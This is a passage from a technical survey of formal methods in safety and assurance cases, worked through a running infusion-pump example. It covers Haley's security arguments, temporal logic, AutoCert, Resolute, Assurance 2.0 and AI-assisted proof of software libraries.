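Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008), in *Security Requirements Engineering*, made a similar division for computer security. Their *outer argument* is a formal proof that a system can meet a security requirement. Their *inner arguments* support the proof's premises in ordinary language, using an extended form of Toulmin's layout. These inner arguments end in *trust assumptions*, statements about the world that the analyst accepts without further argument.

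In their example, a company wants its computer to show personnel records only to human resources (HR) staff. Under the first design, any user who entered a personnel number got the record. The researchers could not construct a proof, because nothing in the design distinguished HR staff from anyone else. The company could post a guard at the door, add a login, or just assume that every user worked in HR, which they considered dubious. They chose the login. The new proof uses these letters:

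- I: the user requests a record.
- V: the system submits the user's credentials for checking.
- C: the credentials are valid.
- Y: the login system answers yes.
- D: the system displays the record.
- H: the user works in HR.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I → V | Premise |
| 2 | C → H | Premise: only HR staff have valid credentials |
| 3 | Y → (V ∧ C) | Premise |
| 4 | D → Y | Premise: the system displays a record only if the answer is yes |
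| 5 | D | Suppose that the system displays the record |
| 6 | Y | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | V ∧ C | Lines 3 and 6 |
| 8 | V | Line 7 |
| 9 | C | Line 7 |
| 10 | H | Lines 2 and 9 |
| 11 | D → H | Supposing D led to H |

The last line is the requirement that if the system displays a record, the user works in HR. Rushby's deletion test can be applied here too. The proof still holds without line 1, because no later line uses it, so the conclusion rests on lines 2, 3 and 4.

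Lines 3 and 4 describe how the login should work, and they rest only on a trust assumption that the programmers implement it correctly. Line 2 is about people, and its inner argument is that the company gives valid credentials only to HR staff, because honest and reliable administrators hand them over in person. The researchers listed rebuttals, such as that a member of HR might be dishonest. To deter such a person, they proposed that the system log every use of HR credentials and email the HR director about any use from outside the department.

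Haley and colleagues also found that their own proof relies on an unstated assumption that the user who requests the record in I is the user whose credentials the system submits in V. Each letter stands for a whole statement, so nothing in the proof guarantees that the two users are the same. In a logic with variables for individual users, the researchers would have had to state this assumption.

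They then tried the method on a British air traffic project on whether controllers could rely on the positions that aircraft broadcast. The outer proof was a chain of four "if … then" premises, starting with the aircraft receiving satellite signals and ending with the controllers having its position. The inner arguments produced 12 rebuttals, including that someone might deliberately broadcast a false position. The project team considered this an unacceptable risk of terrorism, and the researchers added a check that locates a transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches several receivers.

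Some people on the project saw no use in the outer arguments and wanted to go straight to the inner ones, which participants seemed to enjoy. Haley and colleagues replied that the outer argument supplies the assumptions that the inner arguments test. Graydon objects that they do not explain why the outer argument must be formal. The air traffic project supports his objection, because anyone could list the assumptions in a four-link chain without a proof, and the inner arguments revealed the threats. The HR example is better evidence for the formal part, since the failed proof revealed the missing login, although the researchers designed that example themselves.

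### Adding time

Air traffic controllers needed a new position for each aircraft every four to six seconds, but the outer proof contains no notion of time. The researchers simply assumed that each link worked fast enough. Brunel and Cazin (2012), in *Formal Verification of a Safety Argumentation*, used a logic that can express the order of events. Their system was a drone joining ordinary air traffic, together with the organisation that manages the traffic. Graydon quotes their formula for the claim that the drone's detect-and-avoid function is correct. With the outer brackets made explicit, it is:

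G((d_obstacle < d_min) → ((d_obstacle ≠ 0) U (d_obstacle > d_min)))

This formula is in linear temporal logic, where G means "at every moment from now on" and U means "until". It means that whenever the drone is closer to an obstacle than the minimum distance, it eventually gets clear of the obstacle and does not hit it before then.

Graydon prints the formula without the outer brackets. By the usual convention, G would then apply only to the first condition, d_obstacle < d_min, and the formula would be true of a drone that started at a safe distance and later crashed. A specialist would probably work out the intended meaning, but other readers might not. Brunel and Cazin remark, in a passage Graydon quotes, that the argument ultimately has to convince a certification authority, not a specialist in temporal logic.

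For the pump, the claim about air could become G(air_in_line → (¬air_in_vein U flow_stopped)), which means that whenever air enters the line, none reaches the vein before the flow stops. The simpler formula air_in_line → flow_stopped would be true even if the flow stopped after the bubble had reached the patient. Standard linear temporal logic can express only the order of events, so a limit in seconds would need an extension.

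### Premises that look true one at a time

The Desert Bank argument, in which Prolog places a financial company next to a river, is a direct test of the idea that people can judge the premises while a program handles the reasoning. With the names slightly changed, Graydon's three lines are:

```
kind(desert_bank, bank).
next_to(bank, river).
next_to(Thing, Place) :- kind(Thing, Kind), next_to(Kind, Place).
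```

If Thing is Desert Bank, Kind is bank and Place is river, the first two lines meet both conditions of the rule in the third, so the false conclusion follows without any error in the reasoning.

The mistake is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses. Equivocation is an *informal fallacy*, an error that people can see only if they know what the words refer to. A proof checker can catch a *formal fallacy*, because that error is in the form of the argument, whatever its words mean. Prolog would no longer derive the false conclusion if someone wrote `financial_bank` in the first line and `river_bank` in the second, but they would have to notice the two senses before they thought of doing so.

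The same thing could happen with the pump. From "if air enters the line, the pump stops" and "if the pump stops, an alarm sounds", a prover derives that an alarm sounds whenever air enters the line. But "stops" might mean that a valve closes in the first premise and that the motor halts in the second. A bubble could then close the valve while the motor kept running, so the patient would get no drug and no alarm would sound. The engineer who tested the detector would still be right to approve the first premise, as would the engineer who tested the alarm to approve the second.

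Rushby argued that once software had confirmed the logic, scarce experts could concentrate on the evidence and assumptions, taking each item "in isolation". Graydon answers that people can judge whether an argument is sound only by examining how it uses its premises. In his example, engineers have measured a program's running time on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts it. Whether the error matters depends on how the argument uses the figure, since another part of the argument may already allow for interruptions.

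Graydon is right that reviewers cannot safely assess premises one at a time. But a prover would still spare them from checking the steps between premises, and because PVS lists the axioms behind each conclusion, it could help them trace where the argument uses a premise. Graydon also points out that errors in evidence are often a matter of degree, which deleting a premise does not address. Suppose the pump's detector takes half a second to stop the flow, but its makers claimed a third of a second. Deleting the claim shows only that the argument needs some time limit. However, Rushby also suggests changing premises, and if the proof contained the figures, a reviewer could enter half a second and rerun the proof.

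Some later researchers have also tried to automate checks on meaning. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases Using Goal Directed ASP* criticises existing methods for concentrating on structure and describes tools built on a method that Rushby later developed with Bloomfield.

### Whether safety needs a logic of its own

Rushby considers classical logic adequate for the formal part of a safety case. Cassano and Maibaum disagree in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*. They compare "All identified system hazards have been mitigated, therefore the system is safe" with "Pigs can fly, therefore the system is safe". Classical logic treats the two arguments alike, because neither is valid as it stands and either becomes valid with the added premise that its first statement implies its conclusion. Most engineers would say the first is at least the right kind of argument, and Cassano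 and Maibaum want a logic that defines which safety arguments are properly formed.

Cassano and Maibaum illustrate the problem with an appeal to an expert. Given some evidence, a claim is *presumably* true, since an expert says so, *unless* the expert's credentials are inadequate or the evidence is flawed. Classical logic has no counterpart for "presumably", and adding a premise in classical logic never cancels a conclusion. They would therefore base the rules on Toulmin's layout, which includes the qualifier and the rebuttal.

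Another of Cassano and Maibaum's examples, about a reactor's emergency shutdown, can easily be adapted to the pump. The makers could argue that if the detector could miss a bubble on a ward, the bench trials would have been inadequate, and that since the trials were adequate, the detector cannot miss a bubble. A proof checker would accept this argument because the conclusion follows from the premises. Cassano and Maibaum call this reasoning potentially fallacious because the makers need some other way to show that the trials were adequate.

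With Grigorova, they set out a programme for such a logic in *A (Proto) Logical Basis for the Notion of a Structured Argument* (2016). They object that the current notations have no formal semantics, or exact account of what a diagram means and when its reasoning is correct. Their model is natural deduction, Gerhard Gentzen's system of rules for mathematical reasoning. The pump proof above uses two of his rules in the steps from supposing that a is a hazard, to showing that the makers manage a, to concluding that they manage every hazard. For safety, the three gave a working definition of a structured argument and began to work out the rules. They returned to the subject in *Towards Making Safety Case Arguments Explicit, Precise, and Well Founded* (2021).

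In some logics, new information can cancel a conclusion. In the standard example, we conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird and birds can fly, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Rushby accepts that such logics may be useful while engineers are still developing a safety case, but not for judging the finished one. If one report shows that the pump's detector catches every bubble and another shows that it missed one, he would have the makers find out what happened and revise the case until its premises agree, and then use ordinary deduction, rather than rely on a logic that chooses between the reports. This avoids inventing a new logic, but it gives the makers no rule for deciding how many trials would justify the revised claim.

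## Joining machine-checked proofs to informal arguments

Engineers can use a proof in a safety case without translating the whole argument into logic. In the pump's GSN diagram, a machine-checked proof of the dose limiter supports goal G2, that the pump never delivers more than the dose limit, while the rest of the argument is in ordinary English. A single arrow joins the proof to G2, but the diagram includes no explanation of why a proof about a variable in a program is enough to support a claim about a drug entering a patient.

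### Generating an argument from a proof

In *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*, Basir, Denney and Fischer (2011) produced the missing explanation from the proof. Their example was part of the navigation software for a NASA spacecraft. Engineers had designed it as a block diagram, and a commercial code generator had turned the diagram into a program. Nobody had shown that the generator was reliable, so the researchers verified the program rather than the diagram.

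Their tool, AutoCert, takes the program and a *certification file* as input. In this file, engineers write what they assume about the program's inputs, what they require of its outputs, and any informal evidence, such as a record that an expert inspected some test results. The process has four steps:

1. AutoCert looks for code patterns that the generator typically produces, and uses them to work out logical statements that should hold at particular lines.
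2. From these statements it derives *verification conditions*, which are formulas that together imply that the program meets its requirements.
3. A theorem prover tries to prove each condition.
4. Other programs combine the record of this analysis with the informal evidence and draw the result as a GSN diagram.

The diagram's four tiers cover, from top to bottom, the software as a whole, the requirements and components, the lines of code, and the proofs. Some of the lowest branches end in tests, because the researchers tested the library functions and the prover's axioms instead of proving them correct.

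The argument moves from English to logic in the second tier. One requirement was that the software convert navigation data to a coordinate system centred on the Earth. The argument divides this into three claims: that a certain formula expresses the requirement, that the variable in the formula represents the right signal in the engineers' diagram, and that the formula is true of the program. Documents support the first claim, a reviewer's check of the names supports the second, and the proof supports only the third.

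A direct conversion of a proof into GSN contains too much detail. Basir (2010), in *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code*, made a small GSN template for each rule of natural deduction. If the pump makers converted their six-line proof about hazards this way, even line 4, which only closes the supposition made in line 1, would become a separate step in the diagram. Proofs about real programs contain many such book-keeping steps. Basir therefore merged some of them, including chains of inequalities. For example, a ≤ b, b ≤ c and c ≤ d give a ≤ d in one step. The shorter argument is easier to read, but anyone who doubts a merged step has to go back to the proof.

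In *Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Pohl (2012) combined hand-written and generated fragments into a single safety case for an experimental unmanned aircraft, so that a reviewer could trace a concern about the whole aircraft down to its software. They wrote the upper part of the argument from the aircraft's safety analysis and used AutoCert to generate fragments about the software.

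Someone still has to check that the claims match where the fragments meet, because claims that look equivalent may not be. For example, if the dose limit is a total over a day, the generated claim `rate_out <= rate_max` does not establish the hand-written claim that "the limiter enforces the dose limit". A rule about the rate at each moment does not enforce a daily total.

### Formalising only the splits

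AutoCert generates only the software part of the argument. People still decide how to split a claim such as "the pump is safe enough" into smaller ones, and they can easily leave one out. In *Just Enough Formality in Assurance Argument Structures*, Viger and colleagues (2020) formalised these splits and left the rest of the argument informal. They considered a fully formal safety case unrealistic because it would be too complex to write and understand.

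They proved the conditions under which several common ways of splitting a claim are deductive, and made templates from the results. An author starts with a claim and a proposed split, and the template shows which conditions the split must meet. If it meets them all, the step is deductive. Reviewers can also apply the templates to a finished safety case to look for conditions that its authors missed.

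Suppose the parent claim is that everything in a set X has property P. The author divides X into parts X₁ to Xₙ and claims that everything in each part Xᵢ has some property Qᵢ. Two conditions are then enough to make the split deductive:

- **Coverage:** X ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ. Everything in X belongs to at least one part.
- **Strength:** for every x in Xᵢ, Qᵢ(x) → P(x). Whatever has the property in the sub-claim also has the property in the parent claim.

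This holds because anything in X belongs to some part by coverage, has Qᵢ by the sub-claim for that part, and therefore has P by strength. The parts may overlap, because checking something twice does no harm.

A computer can check coverage when X has an exact definition. If the makers divided air bubbles into those under 50 and those over 50 microlitres, a program could report that bubbles of exactly 50 belong to neither part. In the pump's split by hazard, X is the set of all hazards, P means that the makers manage the hazard, and the parts are dose, air and stopping without an alarm. Coverage then means that the hazard log is complete, which is assumption A1. A template can require the makers to state this assumption, but no program can check it.

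The strength condition turns up further gaps:

| Sub-claim | What else must be true for the makers to manage the hazard |
|---|---|
| G2: The pump never delivers more than the dose limit | The limit is safe for this patient and this drug |
| G3: The detector stops the flow whenever air enters the line | The flow stops before the bubble reaches the vein |
| G4: Whenever the pump stops, an alarm sounds and staff notice it | Someone restarts the drug before the patient comes to harm |

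These additions are unsurprising, but the original diagram contains none of them. The makers could reword the sub-claims to include them, or add them as separate claims with their own evidence.

A deductive argument that treats each hazard separately is not enough to show that the pump is safe enough. Three risks that are each tolerable might together be intolerable, and a safeguard against one hazard can make another worse. For example, if the makers set the air detector to react to smaller bubbles, it will stop the pump more often, and staff who hear the alarm all day may begin to ignore it.

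### Rechecking claims after a change

A safety case can become wrong when engineers change the system. Gacek and colleagues (2014) developed Resolute, a language that ties claims to an architecture model, which is a machine-readable description of a system's components and their connections. Resolute takes as input the model, rules for when a claim is true of a model, and the results of any other formal analyses. The tool applies the rules to the model and produces an assurance case.

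For the pump, a simplified rule might be:

`limited(motor) <= every connection into motor comes from dose_limiter`

If an engineer later adds a service port that can drive the motor directly and records it in the model, the claim `limited(motor)` will fail when the makers next run Resolute. In a hand-drawn diagram, the claim would still look as well supported as before. But if a technician fitted the port without updating the model, the check would still pass, so someone also has to compare the model with the pump.

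Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) used proofs instead of architecture models. Their tool, Isabelle/SACM, lets users write an assurance case in the SACM format inside Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. Users write claims in ordinary language and link them to formal definitions, theorems and other evidence, including informal evidence. Isabelle checks that the links point to existing items of the right kind and that the proofs are correct, and it repeats these checks when someone edits the files.

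The researchers tried it on Tokeneer, a system for controlling entry to a secure room, which other researchers had already used to test formal methods. They translated its specification into Isabelle, verified security requirements, and built the security case around the results. They do not think an assurance case can ever be completely formal, because people have to use informal methods to establish that a formal model matches reality.

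Rechecking can catch a broken proof more easily than a change in the theorem's meaning. Suppose the pump's theorem holds for any value of `rate_max`, and someone mistakenly changes the value from 5 to 50 millilitres an hour. Isabelle would accept the proof again, and the linked English claim, that the pump never exceeds the dose limit, would stay the same.

### What the dose-limiter proof leaves open

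The pump makers can now replace the single arrow under G2 with an argument that includes what the proof takes for granted:

- Goal G2: The pump never delivers more than the dose limit.
  - Strategy S2: Argue from the limiter's program to the drug that reaches the patient.
    - Assumption A2: The processor carries out instructions as its manual describes.
    - Justification J2: The proof checker is reliable, and the proof's axioms do not contradict each other.
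    - Goal G5: The formula `rate_out <= rate_max` expresses the dose limit.
      - Solution Sn4: A pharmacist's review of the formula and its units.
    - Goal G6: The formula is true whenever the limiter produces a result.
      - Solution Sn1: Machine-checked proof of the dose limiter.
    - Goal G7: The limiter always produces a result in time.
      - Solution Sn5: Timing tests.
    - Goal G8: The compiled program behaves as its source code does.
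      - Solution Sn6: Tests of the compiled program.
    - Goal G9: The motor takes commands only from the limiter.
      - Solution Sn7: Resolute results and an inspection of the wiring.
    - Goal G10: The drug flows at the rate in `rate_out`.
      - Solution Sn8: Calibration records for the flow sensor.

The proof supports only one of the six goals under S2. The other five need tests, inspections and expert judgement, and a mistake in any of them could lead to an overdose even though the proof is correct.

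G5 is about whether the specification is right. If `rate_max` is in millilitres an hour, a bag of the drug at twice the usual concentration gives the patient twice the dose at the same permitted rate. A pharmacist might notice this at once, even though a mathematician could miss it while checking every line of the proof.

G7 is necessary because many program proofs establish only *partial correctness*, meaning that the result is right if the program finishes. Such a proof would still hold if the limiter froze while the motor kept running at its last speed. Basir and colleagues listed this limit at the top of their generated argument, where they also assumed that rounding errors and the way the processor shares its time between tasks would not affect safety.

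The makers need G8 because the proof is about source code, which a compiler translates into instructions for the processor. They could use a compiler proved correct, such as CompCert, or prove the theorem about the compiled program directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof by two companies that covers a complete compiled program running as a Linux process. With such a proof, the makers could delete G8, but they would still need A2, because the proof relies on a mathematical model of the processor and a damaged chip may not behave like the model.

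G10 concerns the sensors and the motor. If a worn flow sensor reads too low, the controller may speed up the motor to compensate and give the patient too much drug, even though `rate_out` stays within the limit.

J2 guards against a proof that succeeds only because its axioms contradict each other. Basir and colleagues also checked that no requirement appeared among the assumptions, because the proof of that requirement would then be circular.

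Some software projects now publish the assumptions behind their proofs. The Ethereum Foundation did so for SP1, a system with formally verified parts. Its list includes a mathematical model of the RISC-V processor, the tools that translate this model and SP1's own rules into the proof language Lean, and the statements of the theorems.

Mistakes do occur in these places. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break a file-compression program that its makers had verified in Lean. Across 105 million test runs, the program's own code had no memory errors. The tests did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. This supports both sides of the argument about proof, since the verified code did very well in testing but the program as a whole still had faults.

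### How AI has cut the cost of proof

Until recently, evidence like Sn1 took more work than most projects could put in. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Claude restated the expected result of these tests as a mathematical property of the compiled program, then wrote a proof that it holds for every input up to a set size. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs.

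Nobody could read all of these proofs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, gives their length in the title, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion lines. But nobody has to read them to know they are valid. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

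Trying to prove the programs safe also uncovered hundreds of bugs, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (2026). One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination ordinary testing is unlikely to try. Claude fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. Makers who can easily prove a program again after each change have less reason to rely on an outdated proof in a safety case.

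The theorems cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. They show that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). They apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Anthropic also published specifications for programs it could not prove safe. It does not consider the verified libraries free of other bugs.

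A theorem of this kind would support only part of the pump's argument. It would support G6 if the limiter's code contained the assertion `rate_out <= rate_max`, because the theorem rules out failed assertions. It would also remove the need for G8, since Claude's proofs are about compiled programs. But a fuzz test ends after each input, while a pump has to run for days and respond to its sensors and buttons at the same time. The proof would not support G5 either, because Claude can prove an assertion with the wrong units as easily as one with the right units.

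Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing a model of the system. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but other projects have had the same difficulty. One is FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proving that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that its paper, Lean proofs and running code describe the same system. People have to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

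Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to verify the mathematics in one of the company's own papers. The verification took one to two times as long as writing the paper and revealed a real bug. The company found no shortcuts in Claude's work, but it did find mistakes in the definitions that people had to trust, some of which made a theorem weaker than the one in the paper. A proof checker does not detect such mistakes, because it checks only that the theorem has been proved as stated. The company found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people read the definitions and theorem statements.

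## Making each informal step deductive

Viger and colleagues made the splits in an argument deductive and left the other steps alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step above the evidence to be deductive, but keep ordinary language throughout. Safety case authors who cannot honestly say that the lower claims guarantee the higher one have to work out what is missing and add it as another claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's reason is that an inductive step always contains a doubt that nobody has named, since otherwise it would be deductive.

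Their rule, "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", allows exceptions. A team still working on its case can fill a gap with a claim that reads "something missing here". This makes the step nominally deductive, but the claim has no supporting evidence, so it stays in the diagram as a reminder of the gap.

### Reading prose as a proof

*Natural language deductivism* means reading an informal argument as an approximation to a valid proof. Because the premises are only plausible, so is the conclusion. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term as a criticism, because she thought this reading misrepresents how people argue informally. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, adopt the label "with pride". They are concerned only with safety cases and similar documents, whose authors can choose claims that fit together.

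On this reading, each step from evidence to a claim is a premise, and each step from claims to a higher claim is an axiom of the form "if all of these are true, so is that". The argument is valid if each claim that a step relies on is exactly the claim established by the step below. For example, if one step relies on the claim that the pump's flow stops within half a second, the step below must establish that claim, not the weaker claim that the flow usually stops within half a second. In Clarissa, the prototype software for the method, both steps share a single box for the claim, so the wording cannot differ. If the evidence justifies only the weaker claim, the argument is still valid but unsound, and only a person can detect the problem.

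### Five building blocks

Bloomfield and Rushby think authors of free-form arguments have too many choices, so they allow only five kinds of step. The five come from earlier work on CAE by Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, who derived them from the structure of real cases. Each step normally has a *side-claim*, which says why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above. If W is the side-claim, S₁ to Sₙ are the sub-claims and C is the claim above them, the step has this form:

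W → ((S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C)

This is equivalent to (W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) → C, so the side-claim is logically just another sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby draw it separately because it has a different role. Like the other sub-claims, it needs its own support.

| Block | What the step does | What the side-claim must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Divides a claim over hazards, components, modes of operation and so on | The parts cover everything, and the claims about them add up to the claim above |
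| Substitution | Moves from a claim about one thing or property to a claim about another | The two are equivalent for this purpose, or one ensures the other |
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | The precise claim captures what the vague one meant |
| Calculation | Computes or proves a value from other values | The formula applies and its conditions hold |
| Evidence incorporation | Moves from a record to a claim about what people observed | The record is genuine and people produced it properly |

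Decomposition is the easiest step to get wrong. Rushby points out that showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. The same pattern does work for some other properties. For example, a program raises no run-time errors if none of its components does. Sometimes each part needs a different claim. A system that must respond within 10 milliseconds meets that limit if its three components take 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and the mechanism joining them adds no more than 1.

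American companies use substitution when they argue that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The side-claim is that the differences don't matter. In a concretion step, "the system is secure" might become "the system is secure against these threats". A related step replaces a property with a list of requirements. In their argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) break this step's side-claim into three parts: the requirements must be well defined, complete and valid.

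For evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend two steps. Evidence incorporation gives a *measured claim* about what people observed, and a substitution above it gives a *useful claim* about what the observation means. Their example is from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But these planes had survived, so the measured claim should have been that planes can survive heavy damage to the fuselage. Abraham Wald recommended armour where there were no holes. Someone who goes from the counts to the recommendation in one step never has to state which planes were counted.

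### Rebuilding the pump's argument

The pump's argument is set out below in these blocks, with the branch about air in full. The pump is invented, including the times and risk limits.

- Claim 1: The pump is safe enough for adult patients on ordinary hospital wards.
  - *Concretion.* Side-claim A: A pump that stays within the risk limits in the safety plan is safe enough for these wards.
  - Claim 2: The pump's total risk on these wards is within those limits.
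    - *Decomposition by hazard.* Side-claim B: The pump has no other hazards, and if each of the three risks stays within its share, the total stays within the limits, even when hazards occur together.
    - Claim 3: The risk from too high a dose is within its share.
    - Claim 4: The risk from stopping without an alarm is within its share.
    - Claim 5: The risk from air in the line is within its share.
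      - *Substitution.* Side-claim C: Given how often air enters the line, the safety plan tolerates the rate in Claim 6 at that level of confidence.
      - Claim 6: With 95% confidence, fewer than 3 in 1,000 bubbles reach the vein.
        - *Decomposition by safeguard.* Side-claim D: Every bubble has to pass the detector before it can reach the vein.
        - Claim 7: When the detector senses a bubble, the flow stops before the bubble reaches the vein.
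          - *Calculation.* Side-claim E: Nothing else delays the valve.
          - Claim 8: The detector signals within 0.2 seconds.
          - Claim 9: The valve closes within 0.3 seconds of the signal.
          - Claim 10: A bubble takes at least 2 seconds to travel from the detector to the vein.
        - Claim 11: With 95% confidence, the detector misses fewer than 3 in 1,000 bubbles on the wards.
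          - *Substitution.* Side-claim F: The trials were independent, and their bubbles, fluids and tubing were a random sample of those on the wards.
          - Claim 12: The detector sensed the bubble in 1,000 successive trials, and there were no other trials.
            - *Evidence incorporation.* Side-claim G: The log is genuine, the detector was the production model, and the testers would have noticed a miss.
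            - Evidence: Log of the 1,000 bench trials.

The GSN diagram contained only parts of A and B. A context box referred to the definition of "safe enough" without arguing that it was the right one, and assumption A1 stated, without evidence, that the hazard log was complete. The diagram had nothing on how risks combine and nothing from C to G.

Side-claim D is probably the most useful addition. Air can also get in at a loose connector between the detector and the patient, and no number of detector trials would reveal that. If the makers look for evidence for D, they may well find that it is false and have to redesign the tubing.

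The GSN version also stated that the detector stops the flow "whenever" air enters the line, which 1,000 trials cannot guarantee. Claim 11 is weaker, and it follows from Claim 12 and side-claim F by arithmetic. If the detector missed 3 bubbles in every 1,000, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Now that they have a rate, the makers have to decide how many missed bubbles are tolerable, a decision they could avoid when the claim used "whenever".

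The wording of Claim 12 follows an example about reliability testing in *Assurance 2.0*. In the example, an analyst starts with "passed N tests" and then realises that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. The analyst changes the claim to say that the system passed N tests in a row and had no other failures. The pump's makers need the same precision, because "1,000 bench trials with no miss" could describe the best 1,000 out of 1,200.

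Making the steps deductive takes more work. The GSN diagram had one goal about air, while the new version has eight claims and five side-claims, most of which still need evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues say they often omit side-claims from their templates to keep them concise, though a real case would need them. Few practitioners have taken up the method. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies it to an AI system, reports that no more than two of 19 practitioners in a recent study named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. They named two established numerical methods no more often.

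### Moving the expertise into theories

Bloomfield and Rushby try to keep arguments short by moving technical material into separate documents, which they call *theories*. A theory explains a method or a kind of system, including the claims the theory can support and the conditions under which it can support them. Each theory has its own reviewers. The safety case cites the theory and argues only that it is credible and applies to the case.

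Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from Holloway, in which a teenager called Jon wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game and Jon's father wants an assurance case. Holloway's case has four claims: Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. The father could reasonably ask why these four are enough. A full answer would need accident statistics and research on young drivers, which would obscure the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write a separate theory of young men's driving. The case might then contain the same four claims, with side-claims that the theory is credible and applies to Tim.

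A theory for the pump could cover bench tests of air detectors, including how to choose bubbles and fluids, how many trials are needed to support a given miss rate, and how to recognise a miss. It could include a template for the part of the argument from Claim 11 down, with blanks for the detector and the ward. GSN patterns also have blanks, but Bloomfield and Rushby want the template to include its justifications. They compare it to a subroutine that a program calls, whereas other tools treat a template more like text to paste in. Some side-claims can be preconditions, which a team must satisfy before using the template. For example, if the theory covers only clear fluids, a team with a cloudy liquid feed learns at the start that the template does not apply.

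Once experts have approved a theory, the reviewers of each new case only need to check that it fits their case. Clarissa can assemble parts of a case automatically from a library of theories. Reusing theories saves a lot of reviewing, but an error in a theory would affect every case that cites it, and reviewers who trust the approval are unlikely to look for one.

### When the argument is good enough

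An author can always add another side-claim, so they need a criterion for when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby take theirs from the philosophy of knowledge. The author can stop when the case is *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This does not require certainty, but the author must have looked thoroughly for doubts, answered those they could, and examined and consciously accepted the rest.

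For example, a nurse might doubt that the detector works with the cloudy feed. If the wards use the feed, the doubt could change the decision, so the makers must run more trials or forbid that use. If nobody on these wards uses it, the doubt is real but makes no difference to this case. A doubt that nobody has thought of is more serious. If the seam in the casing can spread infection, the case was never indefeasible, however carefully the makers searched, and they had no way of knowing that it wasn't.

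So nobody can confirm that a case meets the standard. People can only judge how well the authors searched for doubts and whether those that remain are credible. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) bases this judgement on the argument's logic, its probability, deliberate challenges to it, and the risks that remain. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives conditions that are easier to check. Every branch must end in evidence, an assumption or an accepted risk, and every objection must be answered or recorded as a risk.

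### Querying a case as a logic program

Members of the same project have automated some of the review. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases Using Goal Directed ASP*, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) translate a case into a logic program and query it. ASP, or answer set programming, is a way of writing rules and exceptions from which a computer draws conclusions. Their solver, s(CASP), works back from a query through the rules that could support it. It treats "not p" as true when it cannot derive p, so it can report missing support as well as contradictions.

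The authors of the case first label each claim with an object, a property and an environment. "The pump is safe enough for adult wards" would become the object `pump`, the property `safe_enough` and the environment `adult_wards`. Software then turns claims and argument steps into rules, evidence into facts, and objections into conditions that block a conclusion. The solver checks six things:

- **Justification.** The top claim follows from the evidence, and no unresolved objection blocks it.
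- **Use of theories.** The case supplies everything that each theory requires, for the right kinds of object.
- **Consistency.** Nothing has two properties that conflict, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks".
- **Adequacy.** A claim has all the supporting properties that it needs.
- **Completeness.** Every object of a given type has a given property.
- **Compatible theories.** The case does not combine theories that clash.

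Murugesan and colleagues demonstrated the checks on a case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies a drone on surveillance missions in their example. One of their rules requires the software to meet its intent, be correct and be innocuous, meaning that it does nothing harmful beyond its purpose. When the last property is missing, s(CASP) prints an explanation that traces the failure to it. Another rule requires the team to have completed every assessment, and s(CASP) reported that the security assessment was unfinished. A compatibility rule checks whether the case mixes theories meant for software of different criticality.

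Apart from the query for the top claim, most of this depends on rules that people write by hand. For the pump, one rule might be:

`:- catches_every_bubble(X), missed_bubble(X).`

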